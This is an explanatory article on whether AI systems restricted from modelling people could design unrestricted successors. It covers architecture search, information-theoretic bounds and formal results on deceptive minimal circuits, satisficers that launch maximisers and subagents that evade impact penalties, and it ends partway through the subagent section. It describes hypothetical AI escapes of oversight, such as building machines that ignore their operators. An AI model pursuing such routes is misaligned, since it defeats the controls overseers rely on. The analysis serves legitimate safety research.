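# Restricted AI systems that design less restricted successors

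## What a restricted AI system is and how it could build an unrestricted one

A restricted AI system is one whose developers deliberately keep it from knowing about, or modelling, some subject. In AI safety research the subject is usually people, the system itself, or both. A system should find it hard to manipulate operators it can't model, or to improve itself without a model of how it works. Several researchers have outlined powerful AI systems for science and engineering that are restricted in this way.

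But engineering includes building AI systems. A restricted system might output all or part of a plan for a new AI system, and whoever carries out the plan could end up with a system that has no restriction. The *designer* is the restricted system that writes the plan, and the *successor* is the new system, regardless of who trains it. *Inheritance* would mean that the designer's restriction carries over to the successor without anyone imposing it again. The problem is whether the restriction does carry over, and what to do if it doesn't.

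Ordinary machine-learning research already contains a small version of the situation. *Composer* (Acun, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for a better language-model layout than that of Meta's Llama 3.2 models. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. It consists of layers, each a mathematical operation that turns one array of numbers into another. Attention layers mix information between positions in a sequence, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each position on its own. The standard layout alternates the two types. A stack of 32 such layers has 2³² possible orders, more than 4 billion. That is too many to try them all, so Acun and colleagues used a search program to choose the order.

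In each round, the program proposes an order of layers, a second piece of software trains a small network with that order, and a test returns one number, the network's accuracy. The program then uses all the orders and scores so far to estimate which order to try next. The test came from a set of exercises in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) that use meaningless symbols instead of human language. The exercises require the network to recall a symbol from earlier in a string, copy some symbols and skip others, or compress the string. The default recall exercise uses strings of 128 symbols drawn from a vocabulary of 16.

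After the search, Acun and colleagues took the most common layer type at each position among the best candidates, enlarged the pattern, and trained the enlarged networks on a huge collection of web text. At sizes from 350 million to 8 billion parameters, these networks made smaller prediction errors than the Llama 3.2 architecture and scored 2 to 2.1 per cent higher on average on later tests. Their training text included what people write to and about each other, whereas the search program had processed only layer orders and scores. Acun and colleagues also tried scoring tiny candidates on a small sample of the web text, but this worked less well. The resulting design only slightly beat Llama 3.2, and its lead shrank with more training.

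The search program cannot model a person because it is too small, not because anyone took something away from it, so it is not a restricted system in the full sense. People also chose the two layer types, both standard in existing language models, and the exercises used for scoring. Poli and colleagues had trained over 500 language models and found that performance on these exercises tracked quality on real text, so the scoring gave the search some knowledge of what modeling language requires. Still, the program needed no model of people to pick an architecture for a network that was then trained on human writing.

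### Training, and the three things a designer can supply

A design is not yet a working system. An untrained network is a set of operations whose adjustable numbers, the weights, hold random values. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* defines weights as the numerical parameters that fix a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritizes parts of its input. Training finds useful values for them. The procedure shows the network an example, measures its error with a formula (the loss), and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form one step is

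w ← w − η∇L(w)

where w stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η for the size of the step.

A language model's loss on one word is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that came next. The loss is about 1.39 when p is 1/4 and about 0.11 when p is 9/10. Over billions of words, the weights come to hold the regularities in the text that help predict it, and many of those are regularities in how people think and behave. Finished weights also carry traces of the process that made them, which *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) lists as knowledge of the task, the biases of the architecture and the dynamics of the optimization.

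A compact way to write this is

W = Train(A, R, D)

where W is the finished set of weights, A the architecture, R the training recipe (the loss function, optimizer, schedule and procedure) and D the dataset. A designer could be the author of A, R or D, or of all three, and people or other programs could supply the rest.

*Architecture.* Composer's layer order is an example. The idea that a program can write an architecture is about ten years old. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a controller program writes a string of symbols that specifies a network's structure. Engineers' code then builds and trains this "child network", and the controller receives the child's accuracy as a score.

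Such a search needs a space of candidates, a way to move through it, and a way to score what it finds. *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues, 2026) used a very wide space, with candidates built from steps as basic as addition and matrix multiplication. Each search tried 1,000 candidates, trained each one briefly, and kept the one with the best score. Starting from nothing, the search matched a standard design on a small collection of Shakespeare's plays. On a harder set of children's stories it did badly, reaching a perplexity of about 18 against the standard design's 9. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) Wide searches with little human guidance are still weak, at least on small compute budgets.

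Some searches do use human writing. The search in *Primer* (So, Mańke et al., 2021) started from copies of an existing language-model design and scored about 25,000 candidates on how well they predicted a corpus of ordinary English. The winner later matched a standard model on a different collection of web text with 4.2 times less computation. The search program didn't read any text itself, but the scores that guided it depended on the English corpus.

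An automated search over programs found Lion, an optimizer (the rule in a training recipe that turns slopes into weight changes). *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) reports that Lion works well across architectures, datasets and tasks.

*Dataset.* Lee (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, generated training data without words using neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells that a neural network updates step by step. Lee reported that a first phase of training on this data improved later language modelling by up to 6 per cent. The benefit is disputed. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reported that models progressively lost what they had learned from synthetic data once training on natural language began.

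### The proposals

The restricted systems proposed as safety measures are far more capable than a layer search. The oldest of these proposals is *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. It describes an AI that understands material objects and technology extremely well but represents minds only through a short list of approved, simplified models. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. "Behaviorist" alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which avoided talk of inner mental life.

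Arbital lists the dangers that such a system might avoid. One is mindcrime, in which an AI simulates a person in so much detail that the simulation is sentient, and then mistreats it. Others are deceiving or manipulating the programmers, modelling distant hostile superintelligences, and recursive self-improvement, in which each version of a system builds a better one. The restriction is supposed to make self-improvement only "somewhat less accessible". The entry also acknowledges that the restriction is very severe and would close off many obvious ways of making progress on AI safety. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted in a comment that the restriction was worthwhile.

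It would also be hard to build. Arbital sketches two broad designs. In one, the AI is allowed to modify itself, but it detects when a modelling problem is turning into a problem about minds and diverts that problem to an approved model. The detector would have to catch every case, including models of things that humans only partly affect, which includes most of what happens in an inhabited place. The other design is a "known-algorithm non-self-improving" AI, whose developers understand all its methods and have shaped them to be poor at modelling people.

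*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gave the underlying device its general name. An epistemic exclusion is a limit that stops an AI from modelling some part of reality, or allows it only a weak model of that part. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that nobody had investigated how to do this in a reflectively stable way, meaning one the AI would not want to undo. This is difficult because facts about one part of the world carry information about others. For example, an AI might have to predict everything except the contents of your basement. The basement affects the rest of the house, so an AI that needs to predict the house well may build something that isn't technically a model of the basement but serves the same purpose.

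In his more precise mathematical example, a very good mathematician must never know whether 333 is prime. The digits of 333 add up to 9, and any number whose digits add up to a multiple of 9 is divisible by 9, so the mathematician must forget that rule, or at least forget it whenever 333 comes up. Calculating 3 × (100 + 10 + 1) would also reveal that 333 is divisible by 3. Yudkowsky did allow that a practical exclusion need not be perfect. It might be enough for an AI to predict people badly enough to be safe and everything else well enough to be useful.

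The basement case has the same structure as the successor problem. Excluding one particular model doesn't exclude another object that could serve the same function. In the basement case, that substitute is part of the same AI, whereas a successor would be a separate system.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) applies the idea to present-day machine learning under the name STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which show what a network computes from its internals, to check that the model is not reasoning about anything outside those subjects. Hubinger's proposed uses include protein folding and nanotechnology. A model without a complex picture of human behaviour should be much less able to trick its operators. Hubinger also suggests that avoiding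 such a picture could make the model less like an agent, since modelling agents such as humans may have the opposite effect.

He cites Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) for the value of avoiding human models. A human model is any internal representation that lets a system predict human beliefs, preferences or behaviour. Their leading worry is about audits. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit network and the plan looks good to the human reviewers. If the AI has no model of what reviewers like, their approval is fair evidence that the plan is good. If it does, the plan may look good because the AI used that model, and the audit is no longer independent. They also argue that bugs are more dangerous in a system that models people, since a flipped sign in an objective about human preferences is worse than one in an objective about puzzles. An accurate psychological model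 is close to a tool for manipulation, and an AI that correctly holds human values becomes a target for anyone who gains by threatening those values. Kumar and Garrabrant also list mindcrime and the chance that a system built to predict agents will develop agent-like parts, though they think this last increase in risk is small. They do not present the arguments as decisive.

### What exactly is restricted

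Developers can restrict an AI system in at least four ways, but only limits on data and on representation limit what it knows.

Limiting an AI's training data withholds evidence about humans, and STEM AI relies mainly on this method. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI that learns in a computer-generated virtual world to be much less likely to develop models of humans than one that learns from human text and video. They admit that some information about humans still gets through. Even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever set it, and it is hard to state a transit problem without saying something about passengers.

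A limit on what a system can represent applies regardless of the data it receives. Epistemic exclusions and Arbital's list of approved models of minds are both examples. This kind of limit is the most direct one on knowledge, and the one that nobody knew how to build when Yudkowsky wrote.

An AI system can also be restricted in its tasks or outputs rather than its knowledge. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* mentions oracles, which only answer questions, possibly from a fixed set. An oracle could know a great deal about its questioners but not be permitted to use that knowledge. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, which the Future of Humanity Institute published in 2019, Eric Drexler describes advanced AI as a collection of services that can include "the service of developing new services", both narrow and broad. A service with a narrow task could therefore produce one with a broad task. Drexler's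 services draw on strong models of what humans approve of, so their safety doesn't depend on ignorance about humans.

Limits on an AI system's goals do not limit its knowledge either. A genie whose only goal is to finish its current task may understand its user perfectly, and its safety depends on that goal.

Real proposals mix these restrictions. The behaviorist genie has limited goals and limited models of minds, while STEM AI combines a data limit with inspection of what the model represents. The mixture affects which restrictions a successor inherits, because keeping a system ignorant of people does not stop it from publishing a network architecture. Its developers would have to ban AI designs separately, as a limit on outputs.

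### Early statements of the problem

What whoever wrote A or R knew is not an input to Train(A, R, D). If a restricted designer supplies a good general method for learning sequences, the people who receive it can train it on conversations as easily as on chemical formulas. A ban on self-modelling has a similar gap, since a designer can still work on other networks, as Composer's search did.

Arbital came close to this point while discussing the known-algorithm design. In that design, the developers monitor every part of the AI, so weak models of people come more or less naturally. They must then stop the agent from "spilling over and creating other human models somewhere else". The entry suggests that this might fit into a general effort against self-modification and the creation of subagents. It also illustrates how much work this could take, with an agent that might try to open a new area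 of human modelling every second, each of which a person would have to check by hand. The entry doesn't specify where "somewhere else" is, so it could be another part of the same program or a separate machine.

Hubinger wrote that keeping STEM AI inside its sandbox is not quite enough, because a model that keeps to its permitted subjects might still build "other models which would consider things outside of the sandbox". His immediate concern was with models that a trained network finds through its own search during meta-learning, or learning how to learn. The problem also arises if engineers take a blueprint the AI has produced and use it to train a model on web text. This case is simpler in one respect, because the engineers supply the missing knowledge themselves.

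Hubinger described the general difficulty in a footnote as one of "forwarding" a safety guarantee from a model to the models it finds. Every scheme he reviewed for controlling what a model tries to do runs into it, but he judged it particularly pernicious for STEM AI. He did not explain why, but a likely reason is that the guarantee for STEM AI comes from the model not thinking about humans at all. A model with no concept of a person cannot check whether its successor has acquired one, whereas a model that understood people and wanted its successor to be harmless to them could at least try to pass the restriction on.

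## Where a successor's knowledge comes from

Whether a successor acquires a concept of a person depends on what it receives during training and afterwards. This can include the designer's output, other data from its builders or surroundings, and random numbers, such as its initial weights. Information theory limits how much it can learn about people from these sources.

S stands for the finished successor and H for the facts about people that a human model would have to capture. D now stands for everything the designer hands over, whether an architecture, a training recipe, a dataset or all three, and E stands for all other data. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average number of bits you learn about one quantity by learning the other. It is zero when the two are unrelated, and one bit when X is the toss of a fair coin and Y is an accurate report of it.

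The data-processing inequality is the theorem that no computation on a body of data can add information about the source of the data. Software can sharpen a blurred photograph of a number plate, but if two different plates would have left exactly the same blur, no software can tell which one was there. A successor is the result of a computation on D, E and random numbers, so

I(S;H) ≤ I(D,E;H)

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give the short proof. One can split the information that D, E and S jointly carry about people in two ways:

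I(D,E,S;H) = I(D,E;H) + I(S;H|D,E) = I(S;H) + I(D,E;H|S)

The term I(S;H|D,E) is what the successor would tell you about people if you already had D and E. It is zero, because everything else that went into S was random. The last term cannot be negative, so I(S;H) cannot exceed I(D,E;H). Splitting the right-hand side of the inequality by source gives

I(S;H) ≤ I(E;H) + I(D;H|E)

The term I(E;H) is the information about people in the other data, E, and I(D;H|E) is what the designer's output, D, adds to that. Restricting the designer reduces only I(D;H|E). If E is empty, a designer with no information about people produces a successor that has none either. But if E is a copy of the web, I(E;H) is very large however restricted the designer is.

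Li and colleagues derived a bound of this form to explain when synthetic data (training data from an automated pipeline) improve a model. Applying their mathematics to restricted designers is a new argument that they don't make. Their result for repeated training also applies here. When each model learns only from the previous model's output, information about the outside world can't increase from one generation to the next. A restriction on knowledge of people would therefore be fully inherited through any number of generations in such a sealed loop, but a single outside source at any generation would remove that guarantee.

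A successor can gain knowledge from the system that filters its training data, as well as from the data itself. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studied models retrained repeatedly on synthetic examples that a separate verifier had filtered, and found that in the long run the model converges to the verifier's knowledge. If a restricted designer writes a dataset and a web-trained model picks out the good examples, the successor can learn about people from the selection.

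Inspecting D alone doesn't show how much it adds. Someone who has an encrypted message can read it with the decryption key, even though the key by itself contains nothing about the message. A designer's output could likewise contain nothing recognizable about people and still add a lot when combined with E. This can only happen if the designer has had contact with something connected to both people and E, so a designer with no such contact adds exactly zero.

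### Counting the bits

Suppose a restricted designer tries 1,000 architectures, as in each of Woehrle and colleagues' searches, and someone scores each one on human text. A 10-bit score has 1,024 possible values, enough to report accuracy to about a tenth of a percentage point. The designer therefore receives at most 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, from the 1,000 scores. A one-terabyte corpus holds up to 8 trillion bits, 800 million times as many.

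Even 10,000 bits is a high estimate. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) uses mutual information to measure how much a data analyst's choice of what to report depends on accidents in the data. By this measure, picking the best of m results uses at most log₂ m bits. If the designer fixes all 1,000 candidates in advance and hands over the top scorer, its choice carries at most about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000) about the test. To get near 10,000 bits, the designer would have to adapt each candidate to the earlier scores.

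The figure for the corpus is also too high, because much of any English text can be predicted from what came before. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) cites a classic estimate of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. At one byte per character, a terabyte of English then holds roughly a trillion bits instead of 8 trillion. If only one in a thousand of those bits concerned people, there would still be a billion of them, 100,000 times as many as the scores could pass on.

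Arora and Zhang also estimated the size of a blueprint for each of two well-known image classifiers, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-264. They counted the bits needed by an imagined expert who knew everything about the field up to the day someone assembled a set of test images, and nothing discovered since. The architecture and training recipe together took between 362 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they converted English into bits and how much they assumed the expert already knew. The expert would start from different random weights and end up with a different network of similar accuracy.

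A blueprint of that size has no room for a detailed model of people, but a dataset does. A designer that hands over gigabytes of examples could pass on a great deal, including signals that no reader would notice.

### Bits are not skills

The bound applies to all the information a system holds, including information it cannot use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but are useless until someone decrypts them. The paper proposes a measure for observers with limited computing power, and by that measure computation can create usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure, points out that this does not violate the data-processing inequality. Processing makes existing information easier to use without adding any.

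*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) separates what a limited observer can learn from data from what looks random to it. Among all programs that run within a time limit, one gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the program and whatever it fails to predict. The length of that program is the data's *epiplexity*, which measures the structure available to such an observer. One of the paper's motivating cases is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in board games from the rules and self-play, with no human games. By Shannon's measure it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the learning algorithm are both short.

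When E is empty, the bound rules out knowledge specific to people, such as their languages or the habits of one operator. But AlphaZero needed no such knowledge to beat people. A successor trained on abstract games could become very good at outwitting opponents in general, and some of that skill might work on its operators.

The distinction implies that when E is web text, the designer still influences what its successor learns. Finzi and colleagues note that one could replace the time limit with another constraint, such as the set of models that a given architecture and training procedure can reach. A designer supplies that set, so it could add zero bits about people and still determine how much its successor extracts from the web.

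The inequality also sets only an upper limit on the successor's knowledge of people. It proves that the successor is ignorant of people when E is empty, but not when E is web text. The evidence that training on such text does produce models of humans comes from language models themselves.

### What the route requires

An unrestricted successor needs a designer that is good at designing learners. A system trained in mathematics, programming and engineering might well be, since machine learning draws largely on those subjects, but a system that knows only protein structures won't be. The designer also needs a way to tell which of its designs are better. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a self-improving system must judge proposed changes by criteria that don't reduce to its own current output. If one family of models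 proposes the changes, sets the target and judges the results, a rising score may only mean that the models' outputs agree more with one another. The exercises with meaningless symbols that guided Composer's search provide the outside test required, and they contain almost no information about people.

In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler wrote that people still had to define the spaces that automated searches explored, and he expected this to remain true for some time. Woehrle and colleagues got weak results when they searched a much wider space, which fits his expectation. But small search programs are a poor guide to what a far more capable restricted system could do.

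Someone or something must then run the training, which takes hardware, electricity and usually engineers. A blueprint that nobody carries out is harmless.

Finally, the successor needs open data or an open environment, meaning one with people in it. E includes whatever arrives after training, so a successor that starts out knowing nothing and then talks to customers will learn about people as surely as one that read the web first. If builders instead kept it in a computer-generated world, the kind of setting that *Thoughts on Human Models* favours, E would stay close to empty. But the builders would then be imposing the restriction again, and the successor would not have inherited it.

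The route closes if any one of these conditions fails. Keeping the designer ignorant of people removes none of them.

### Who builds the successor

In the simplest case, people build the successor on purpose. They take an architecture that the restricted system designed and train it on web text, because that is the obvious way to get a useful product. The designer has manipulated nobody, so in that respect its restriction worked, but the safety argument for the designer doesn't extend to the product. The extra danger is limited to the improvement in the design, since the same engineers could have trained an ordinary architecture on the same text. The restricted system has changed little if that improvement is 2 per cent, but a great deal if it is the difference between a weak system and a very powerful one.

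In another case, the designer itself causes the successor to exist. It might start a training job on computers it can reach, or place the necessary code inside a larger program that its operators run without understanding every part. A designer with no models of humans should be bad at persuading anyone to run its code and at guessing what a reviewer will overlook, which gives some protection. That protection is lost if the system can launch the job and fetch the data without anyone's help. The system could do this without any interest in people. For example, a system built to improve predictions in chemistry might train a learner on every file within reach simply because more data gave lower error.

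A learner can also arise unnoticed inside the restricted system, which was Hubinger's immediate concern. *Thoughts on Human Models* describes one way this might happen. Predicting the behaviour of agents that choose actions for their consequences can turn into a search through possible programs, some of which are such agents.

The information bound is more reassuring about this hidden learner than about a successor that people or the system build outside, because the hidden learner receives only the data that the system receives. If the developers restricted that data, the same restriction automatically applies to the inner learner. If they restricted only what the system may represent, and data about people kept coming in, the inner learner could build the forbidden model itself. This is Yudkowsky's basement problem, with a learned subprogram substituting for the missing model. Arbital suggests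 that a behaviorist genie might need a test that can screen every possible self-modification and subprogram. Building such a test would be much harder than filtering a dataset, because the test would have to withstand attempts to find loopholes and still approve enough harmless computations to make up an entire AI.

### Self-modelling and the design of other systems

A ban on self-modelling stops a system from representing its own weights, code or situation. To design a different system, it needs other facts, such as how a type of layer behaves or which optimizers converge.

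In his Future of Humanity Institute report, Drexler distinguishes the recursive improvement of AI technology, which he describes as "stable systems build stable systems", from agents that improve themselves. He treats this distinction as a point in favour of safety, because development can then proceed in steps that people inspect and test. But it also means that developers who forbid self-improvement have not forbidden recursive improvement.

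A stricter ban faces the problem of linked facts. A neural network that learns how neural networks behave also learns a good deal about itself, even if it can't tell that the facts apply to it. It is in the position of Yudkowsky's mathematician, who must not find out whether 333 is prime. To close off every path to self-knowledge, the developers would have to remove the system's knowledge of machine learning, along with much of the statistics and optimization from which a capable system could reconstruct it. That would probably prevent successor design, but it would also ban a field of engineering and so make a system whose purpose is engineering less useful.

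Arbital's restriction on the behaviorist genie covers modelling human minds and other AI minds, as well as self-modelling. A defender of the genie could therefore reply that a strict version couldn't design a capable learner, because that would mean modelling an AI mind.

The reply would succeed if a designer had to predict what its learner would think, but current methods mostly require much less. Composer's program predicted only accuracy, a single number, from a list of layer types, and left the rest to training. Skinner would have had little reason to object to such a model, because it relates an input to a response with nothing in between. The blueprints that Arora and Zhang measured also leave the weights entirely to training, and if a finished network has anything like a mind, most of it would be in the weights.

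Developers could tighten the rule so that predicting a network's accuracy counts as modelling a mind. They would then have to distinguish minds from fitted curves, since a regression line also learns from data. A cautious boundary would forbid a lot of ordinary statistics, while a lax one would still allow a designer to model small learners. That may be all the designer needs, since Composer's layout came from tests on small networks that people later enlarged.

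The defender's reply is still partly right about very capable successors. Designing them might require reasoning about how they will generalize or what goals they will acquire, which a strict behaviorist would do badly. But the behaviorist might still produce a powerful successor by trial and error, with even less idea of how that successor would behave.

### Does good design require knowledge of people?

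Another objection comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. If a set of objects can be labelled yes or no in any way, then for each labelling that marks an unseen object yes, there is another that marks it no and agrees everywhere else. So averaged over all labellings, any method of predicting unseen labels is right exactly half the time. A learner does better than chance only if its built-in preferences suit the problem. A designer that knows nothing about human data should therefore have no way to build a learner suited to that data.

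The no free lunch theorem gives equal weight to every possible labelling, and almost all of them are noise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all strings can be shortened by k bits or more, so at most about one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Real datasets can be shortened by far more than 20 bits. A learner that prefers simple patterns therefore has an advantage on many kinds of real problems, even if its designer doesn't know which kind it will face.

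Researchers took tables of data from fields such as click prediction and airline delays, rearranged the rows into images, and trained networks built for computer vision on them. The networks learned the real labels better than random labels, and for most of the tables the researchers could prove that the error was well below what guessing would produce. Clicks record human behaviour, so an architecture designed for photographs was already suited to learning something about people. Untrained language models with random weights also favoured simple continuations of number sequences.

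This answers most of the objection. A designer has to know that the world is full of simple regularities, which it can learn from physics as well as from psychology. The evidence is imperfect, because the vision networks were designed by people, who know a lot about the world. Another version of the theorem also still holds: for every learner, there is some task on which it fails and a different learner succeeds. But nothing suggests that human text is such a task for general-purpose architectures.

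Knowledge of the target helps with efficiency, as the English scores did in *Primer*. At 10 bits for each of about 25,000 candidates, those scores carried at most 250,000 bits, or about 31 kilobytes. A restricted designer could receive that much information without reading any text.

### Facts about people in abstract tasks

Any designer may also know something about people from the start, because people leave traces in even abstract tasks. Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, expect more of this information to leak through when someone has tuned the tasks to stand in for problems about people. They also suspect that modelling humans may be the best way to do well on some tasks. If so, training would reward a system for making full use of whatever information leaked through.

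If they are right, I(D;H) is never quite zero, and even a successor in a sealed loop may know something about people. The amounts are small compared with a training corpus. A thousand pages of task descriptions, at 3,000 characters a page and one bit a character, come to 3 million bits. Each accept-or-reject verdict adds at most one bit, while written comments on how the system reached its answer can add thousands. This information matters mainly for a successor with no other source of knowledge about people, since one trained on the web has a vastly larger source.

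The number of bits a designer's output carries about its operators can mislead as a measure of risk. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that low mutual information does not make bad events very unlikely. Suppose the output would match some weakness of the operators by chance once in a million times. If it carries one bit of information about them on average, it could match as often as once in 40 times. The content of the bits also matters. At one bit per character, the fact that reviewers read only the summary takes about 30 bits to write down, and a system trying to get a bad plan approved could do more with that fact than with a gigabyte of text about cooking.

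## Formal results on agents that build other agents

The information bound limits what a successor can learn about people, but it doesn't determine what sort of successor a designer would choose to make. Researchers have studied the closely related question of whether an agent with some safe property will build agents that also have it. An agent here is a system that chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve a goal. Most of the results are discouraging, though each depends on assumptions about how the agent chooses.

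### The forwarding problem

Hubinger described the forwarding problem in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), a post about how developers could ensure that a trained model never behaves unacceptably. One of his hard cases is meta-learning, where training selects a model that then receives new data and runs its own search to select a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation.

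Developers may have strong evidence that the model isn't deceiving them, but that evidence doesn't cover the policy, which the model's search selected by a different criterion. In Hubinger's example, a model has learned to pick the policy with the lowest expected error on the data it is given. The model can do this honestly and still pick a dishonest policy. Even if developers check the policies it finds for 10,000 datasets, the next dataset can produce one that nobody has checked.

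Hubinger adds that a deceptive model could cause harm through the search itself, by favouring policies aligned with its own goals over those aligned with the developers'.

### The smallest circuit that solves a task

Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) works out a theoretical example in answer to a question from Paul Christiano, who had argued that the simplest program that solves a hard task may be deceptive. As Hubinger explains the argument, many short programs are powerful optimizers with simple goals, few simple goals are ones that people would endorse, and a program with a bad goal may perform well in training because doing so gets it selected.

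Christiano left open whether choosing the fastest program would avoid the problem. It might, because a deceptive program has to spend time working out whether it is still in training, and an honest program can skip that step. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* compares the honest program to an employee who thinks only about the task, and the deceptive program to one who also thinks about how the work will look to the boss.

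Hubinger measures speed by the size of a circuit, a loop-free network of logic gates. His argument starts with n tasks. Each is a set of states and actions, with probabilities for the starting state and for each move between states, and a reward for each action. Vᵢ(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns on task i. He then makes two assumptions:

- The smallest circuit that averages at least B across the n tasks works by searching for a good policy and then running it.
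- On at least one of the tasks, the policy that this search finds is deceptive.

The next step joins the n tasks into one large task. It opens by picking one of the original tasks at random, with equal chances, and then proceeds exactly as that task would, with no way to cross into another. The average reward on the large task is therefore

V*(π) = (1/n) Σ Vᵢ(π)

A circuit scores at least B on the large task exactly when it averages at least B on the original tasks, so the smallest circuit that reaches B is the same for both. That circuit is the one that searches, and the large task includes the case where its search goes wrong. The large task is therefore a single task whose smallest solution behaves deceptively.

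The pressure for speed doesn't carry over to the policy, because the fastest search doesn't find the fastest policy. Suppose one search takes a million operations and finds a policy that takes 1,000 operations to run. Another takes a billion operations and finds a policy that takes only 100. The totals are 1,001,000 and 1,000,000,100, so selection for speed favours the first search and its slower policy. If the faster search works by trying simple policies, Christiano's worry about simple programs applies again to the policy it finds.

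A commenter on the post doubted the assumption about search, arguing that if speed is all that matters, the fastest program should skip the search and contain the finished policy, or even a giant table of answers. Hubinger replied that a table grows with the number of problems it has to cover, while a learning algorithm stays the same size, so with enough problems the learning algorithm does better. For example, he would be surprised if any method of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function did much better than following the slope downhill.

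That reply is persuasive for very broad sets of tasks but weaker for narrow ones. Hubinger also warns that the example doesn't apply straightforwardly to real machine-learning systems. Ordinary training doesn't look for the smallest circuit, since engineers fix the network's size before training starts. The result disproves a general guarantee but provides no estimate of how often the failure would happen.

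Later attempts to repair the guarantee have made little progress. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews several, including a toy model by James Lucassen in which a search runs one program for a step, adds a second, runs both for a step, and so on indefinitely. The number of steps run per new program controls how strongly the search favours fast programs over ones early in the list. Lucassen wanted to find a setting at which selection for speed would pick a search that also selects for speed, but the model behaved too discontinuously to give a useful answer. Hubinger's own *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) adds that memory weakens the case for favouring speed even without an inner search, because a deceptive model could store its conclusions about what its trainers want and look them up with little computation.

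### Satisficers that launch maximisers

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, is about an agent that acts in the world, whereas the circuit result concerns a search inside a model. A maximiser takes the action with the highest expected score. A satisficer accepts any action whose expected score reaches a threshold, which sounds safer because it has no need to get as much value as possible out of everything around it.

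Suppose the score is the probability of finishing a task and the threshold is 0.90. The satisficer's own plan would succeed with probability 0.92. It could also write and launch a maximiser with the same goal, which would succeed with probability 0.99. Both numbers exceed 0.90, so both actions satisfy the rule. The comparison leaves out whatever the maximiser does to gain the extra 0.07, such as seizing more computers than the task needs.

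Armstrong's argument rests on an inequality. If U is the score and E the expected value, then

E(U, given an agent that maximises U) ≥ E(U, given an agent that satisfices U)

A maximiser always takes the action it estimates to be best, while a satisficer sometimes takes a worse one. If the two agents are otherwise equal and nobody punishes an agent merely for being a maximiser, a strategy that would meet the threshold for a satisficer should also meet it when handed to a maximiser. When the strategy is complicated and the handover is simple, the handover is also the easier way to meet the threshold.

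The inequality does not fully support the title. Several commenters pointed out that a satisficer whose own plan already scores 0.92 does not need to change, and Armstrong agreed that it would be indifferent and would need some way to break the tie. One commenter did find a case where the satisficer has to change. Sally, a satisficer who needs an expected 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she can reach her threshold only by rewriting herself.

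Other commenters said that Armstrong had defined satisficing badly, and that the score itself should be capped. Consider a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. Its expected yield is 10 paperclips, so Armstrong's satisficer with a target of 9 would accept it. An agent that counts only the first 9 paperclips values the gamble at almost nothing and would choose to make 9 instead. Armstrong answered that this second agent is a maximiser with a capped score. It could still take extreme measures to become slightly more certain that it has its 9 paperclips, such as counting them over and over.

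Armstrong also tried adding a rule that the expected score must never fall below the threshold in future. The agent can satisfy this by blinding itself or switching off as soon as it reaches the threshold, because it then can't receive evidence that would lower the expected score. A rule against becoming or launching "a maximiser or something similar" would address the problem directly, but he thought it would be very tricky to write. A ban on self-modification wouldn't be enough. One commenter noted that a satisficer that can't change its own code could still build a maximiser as a separate machine. That machine might also keep running after the satisficer had reached its threshold.

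### Impact penalties and subagents

Armstrong found a similar loophole in impact measures, which penalize an agent for changing the world, or gaining the power to change it, more than its task requires. He titled a 2015 post *The subagent problem is really hard*. A subagent is another agent that the original one creates.

A penalty on power might take the form

score = R(a) − |P(a) − P(nothing)|

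where R(a) is the reward from action a, P(a) is the agent's own ability to achieve a range of other goals after that action, and P(nothing) is its ability if it does nothing. Suppose that taking over a factory would bring a reward of 20 but raise the agent's power from 10 to 60. The score is 20 − 50 = −30, so the agent leaves the factory alone. Now suppose it builds a separate machine that takes over the factory, pursues the same reward and ignores the agent's orders. The reward is still 20, the agent's own power is still 10, and the score is +20. The machine could even hold down its builder's power to keep the penalty at zero.

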